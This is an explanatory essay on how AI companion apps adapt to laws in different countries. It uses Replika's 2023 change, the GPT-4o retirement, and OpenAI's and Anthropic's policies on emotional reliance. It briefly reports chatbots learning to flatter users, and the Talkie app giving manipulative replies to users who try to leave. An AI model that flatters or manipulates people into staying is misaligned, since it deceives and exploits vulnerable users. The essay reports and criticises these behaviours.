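Companies usually serve every country with one model, so the warmth and flattery it learns in training tend to appear in all of them. These traits are also hard to control. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by an OpenAI employee, explains that a model's behaviour reflects both deliberate design and how that design generalises, sometimes unintentionally. For example, a model that developers reward for comforting people might also start praising bad essays. A habit of agreeing is harder to filter out than a phrase like "I love you", because each agreeable sentence looks harmless.

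A large developer could vary a chatbot's warmth by country with a steering vector, the method Kirk and colleagues used in their trial. A small companion company that rents its model usually can't do this, so it has to rely on instructions and filters.

Users experience all the layers as one character and can't tell which one has changed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of the discussions about models included complaints that a companion's personality had drifted although the model's version had stayed the same. A new filter, new instructions or the ordinary variation in a model's replies could have caused the drift.

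### How Replika changed in February 2023

In early 2023, Luka removed sexual role-play from Replika for users everywhere, without warning them. Replikas began answering sexual suggestions with lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a Replika named Lily Rose and had marked the two of them as married in the app. Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, reports that Lily Rose began rebuffing him early that February. In the same weeks, Luka blocked the whole app in Italy to comply with the Garante's order.

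On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original Replikas, including the sexual role-play. New users didn't get this option. For Italy, Luka later proposed a free version and a paid version that allowed romance but not sex. Under that plan, long-time users in Italy would have got back a more restrained companion than long-time users in the United States.

Accounts differ on whether the Italian regulator's order caused Replika's worldwide change. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the worldwide removal as a response to the order. Eugenia Kuyda, chief executive of Luka, told Tong that neither Italy nor investors had caused it. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* reports that she also said the filters had been in the works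 long before the order.

The dates make a connection plausible. The Garante's president signed the order on 2 February, and the researchers date the removal to the next day. Luka also had a motive, because other European authorities could have followed Italy and the company risked very large fines. When it asked the Garante at the end of March to lift the order, Luka listed the new limits on sexual chat among the measures it had taken.

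However, a company asking a regulator for leniency will mention anything that helps. The order applied only to Italy, where Luka had cut off every user, so it gave Luka no legal reason to change Lily Rose in Denver. Luka also probably did not build a worldwide filter overnight, and it had commercial reasons to want one, since many large investors avoid businesses connected with pornography. Judging by the dates, Luka was probably already preparing the change, and the order may have made it act sooner or more abruptly. The case is therefore weak evidence that national orders change products worldwide. The Italian plan is much better evidence of what a regulator can achieve in its own country.

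### What users lose when a character changes

The users' distress is better documented than its cause. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day afterwards, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. There was no comparable shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad, and 40 of them linked the sadness to having lost the Replika altogether.

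Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. These came from people upset enough to post, so they can't show how many of Replika's two million users became ill. Mentions of refunds rose more, from 3 to 321.

Customers complain when any product gets worse, so the researchers also tested whether this was grief or ordinary disappointment. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good and used a 100-point scale to measure how they expected to feel. The users expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as their Replika (75 points each), but they expected to mourn the Replika more than any app, car or brand. They rated mourning at 64 for the Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

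In an experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined that their app had been updated. Those told that their companion had turned cold scored 51 for mourning, while those told that nothing had changed scored 8. An offer from the company to restore the old companion lowered the first group's score only to 39. It raised the second group's score to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. These were reactions to imagined events, but they fit what Replika's users wrote about a real one.

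Users can feel a loss even when their companion improves. In a further experiment, users who imagined a companion with better language skills scored 21 for mourning, compared with 14 for those who imagined no change. The score was 40 when the improved companion could also be in love with more than 600 other people.

General-purpose chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion and found its successors "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) regretted not getting to say goodbye.

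The change reached every country at once. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and an English-speaking user who felt they had lost a companion. Other English-speaking users complained about the new model's reasoning. These selected comments can't show whether either group minded more. Replika's users seem to have taken their loss harder than ChatGPT's users did. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a comparison of Reddit posts found more sadness after the Replika update, and more talk of having lost the companion's persona entirely.

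A company that has to change a character for legal reasons may not be allowed to offer the old one back. It can still give notice, explain the change outside the conversation, and let people save their chats. Luka didn't explain its change in advance, so many users first noticed it when their chatbot partner turned them down.

### Five strategies and their costs

A company can apply one strict policy worldwide, as Replika did when it removed sexual role-play. This approach is the cheapest to run because the company tests only one version, and users who travel keep the same companion. But it denies adults everywhere content that most countries forbid only to children. It also may not satisfy every law, since applying New York's limits on memory worldwide could breach Australia's duty of care.

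OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT is closer to a global minimum with local additions. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that localisation may affect language or tone but can't change the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must say what type of information is missing and why. This seems a sensible safeguard against hidden censorship, but it suits limits on affection less well. Read literally, it would require ChatGPT to tell a teenager in New York that the law had removed an "I missed you", which might be worse than saying it or leaving it out. The main drawback of this strategy is that the company has to track each country's law and retest its local rules whenever the model changes.

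Separate versions for different ages suit companies that serve many countries, because most of the laws protect people under 18. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17, which include encouraging offline relationships and taking extra care over romantic role-play. CW Pakistan reports that ChatGPT may not act as a teenager's boyfriend or girlfriend, even in a story. OpenAI was also introducing software that predicts users' ages. Anyone it can't confidently identify as an adult gets the teenage version until they verify their age, so some adults have to either show a document or use a more reserved chatbot.

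OpenAI's teenage version would still not satisfy New York by banning the chatbot from playing a boyfriend, because the state will also forbid chatbots to give a 16-year-old their opinion of a short story. OpenAI would therefore need to add restrictions for users in New York.

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, runs Xingye for users in China and Talkie for users abroad. Each app can follow its own market's rules, and the Chinese service can keep its data separate. The arrangement also lets a company treat one group of users better than another. Talkie had one of the highest rates of manipulative replies in the 2025 farewell tests. China's rules now require Xingye to let users leave promptly, but they don't protect Talkie's users. Repeating the tests on both apps would show whether MiniMax treats the two groups equally when they try to leave.

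Separate versions also make it easier for governments to ask for changes unrelated to safety. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes a planned chatbot for the United Arab Emirates that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* adds that OpenAI is adjusting an existing model because training a new one would cost more. A political line seems more troubling in a companion than in a search tool, because people tell a companion things they wouldn't tell an official.

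The last strategy is withdrawal. Luka withdrew Replika from Italy, ByteDance removed the characters from Doubao, and Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version, though teenagers could still use its general assistant. Withdrawal is quick and ends the company's legal exposure for new conversations, but it also abandons the most attached users, some of whom will move to a product with fewer safeguards.

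### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about reliance

The two companies' published character policies differ most in how they decide that reliance has gone too far. OpenAI judges it by its effects. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. When ChatGPT detects this, it should encourage contact with other people and professional help. OpenAI updated its default model to do this on 3 October 2025, and says that replies that didn't meet its standard fell by 65% to 80%. That figure comes from the company's own tests and clinicians, and measures the model's replies rather than whether users became less dependent.

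Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 for its general-access Claude models, gives more weight to whether users would endorse their reliance on Claude on reflection. Claude may give emotional support while also helping the person find support elsewhere in their life, but it shouldn't flatter people or try to maximise their use of it.

These tests could lead to different conclusions about Ines, who has cancelled two dinners with her sister to talk to Rowan and says she is happy. OpenAI's definition supports intervening, because the chatbot is displacing her sister. Anthropic's leaves more room for her to decide, on reflection, that she prefers her evenings this way. Applying it would show her more respect as an adult, but it is harder to apply because a chatbot has to guess what she would endorse, and a dependent person may endorse almost anything that lets the relationship continue.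 It would be better to use both tests, with the chatbot raising the cancelled dinners once and dropping the subject after she answers.

OpenAI's policy is the more explicit about local law. The *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the rules at the top, which cover matters such as serious violence and child abuse. Below them are rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by a user's age, then the instructions of companies that build on its models, then those of users. Localisation can override only the lowest level, the adjustable guidelines, unless the law requires more. That exception covers all the companion rules in New York, California and China.

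Anthropic's constitution has no comparable scheme for countries. It mostly explains how Claude should weigh competing considerations, with fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases. It also tells Claude not to help a business break privacy or consumer-protection law at users' expense, and not to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A small companion company that built Rowan on Claude would therefore have a chatbot that already met Washington's rule against claiming to be human, but the company would have to write the rest of its national rules itself.

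OpenAI treats its limits on erotica as rules it can vary by age. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* barred erotica except in contexts such as science, history, news and art, but said the company was exploring a "grown-up mode". Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* describes OpenAI's plan, announced that autumn, to allow verified adults more explicit conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "not the elected moral police of the world." Luka, by contrast, had restricted sexual content in 2023. Both companies treated sexual content as a setting to switch on or off for a group of users, which is much easier than changing how affectionate a model is.

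Neither document describes a whole product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as separate from the rules for the model. OpenAI also acknowledges there that training can lag behind the written rules or teach the model something inconsistent with them. A regulator should therefore read a character policy as a statement of intent and test the product itself.

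### One romantic app in four cities

The table shows what the law would mean in four cities for Ines, now 30, and Leo, 16, if both wanted the same romantic app.

| City | Ines, 30 | Leo, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | Romance is legal. The company needs a valid ground for storing her chats and must make clear that Rowan is an AI. | The Garante expects an adults-only app to keep him out. The proposed KIDS Act would bar simulated relationships likely to make him dependent. |
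| New York | Romance is legal, with reminders at the start and every three hours. From 1 January 2027 she must first prove her age. | From 1 January, Rowan may not claim feelings or a relationship, flatter him, or use what he confided in an earlier session. |
| Shanghai | Romance is legal, with a reminder after two hours. The company must record an emergency contact and warn her if she seems dependent. | He can't have a virtual partner, even if his parents agree. |
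| Sydney | Romance is legal. | The app must keep sexual material from him. The new law will also bar simulated intimacy that encourages dependence in place of people. |

The company could begin with the rules that suit everybody. It could train Rowan to accept a goodbye, never to belittle a user's family and never to claim to be human. The law already requires some of this. In Shanghai, users must be able to leave promptly, and in Milan it must be clear that Rowan is an AI. These rules are also unlikely to take away anything Ines wants. Rowan will carry these trained habits into every country anyway, so it makes sense to get them right once.

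The company could then refuse Leo in all four cities, even though the law may allow a chaste romance with a 16-year-old in Sydney, and in Milan until the KIDS Act passes. To offer one, it would have to design and test a teenage romance for only two cities, with no trials on children to show that it was safe, and Apple would still rate the app 18+. If the company wants teenage customers, it would do better to offer Leo a study coach with no romantic role. The coach would still need local settings, because in New York it would have to start each session with no record of earlier ones, while in Sydney it could keep a note that he had talked about harming himself.

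Ines's Rowan could have the same personality in Milan, New York and Sydney. When she types that she is going to bed, it could reply "Good night, I love you. Good luck with the interview" in all three cities. Only the features around the conversation would differ, such as New York's reminder every three hours and its proof of age. The company shouldn't collect an emergency contact in Milan just because Shanghai requires one, since European law allows it to hold only the data it needs.

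The company would need a separate product for Shanghai, where it would have to pass a safety assessment, register its algorithm and check users for signs of dependence. It would struggle to justify those checks on users in Milan. A business the size of MiniMax can make a separate product, but a start-up with one app would probably stay out of China, at least until the rest of its business could pay for a second app.

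The arrangement is most likely to fail when Ines moves. If she flies from Milan to New York in January without proving her age, Rowan will have to stop saying it loves her and stop mentioning her old boss. To her, this could look like the sudden coldness that Replika's users mourned. The company can prevent most of the harm by offering her the age check before she leaves. If she declines, the app should tell her in an ordinary notice that New York law has changed what Rowan may say, so she doesn't have to learn it from Rowan's replies.
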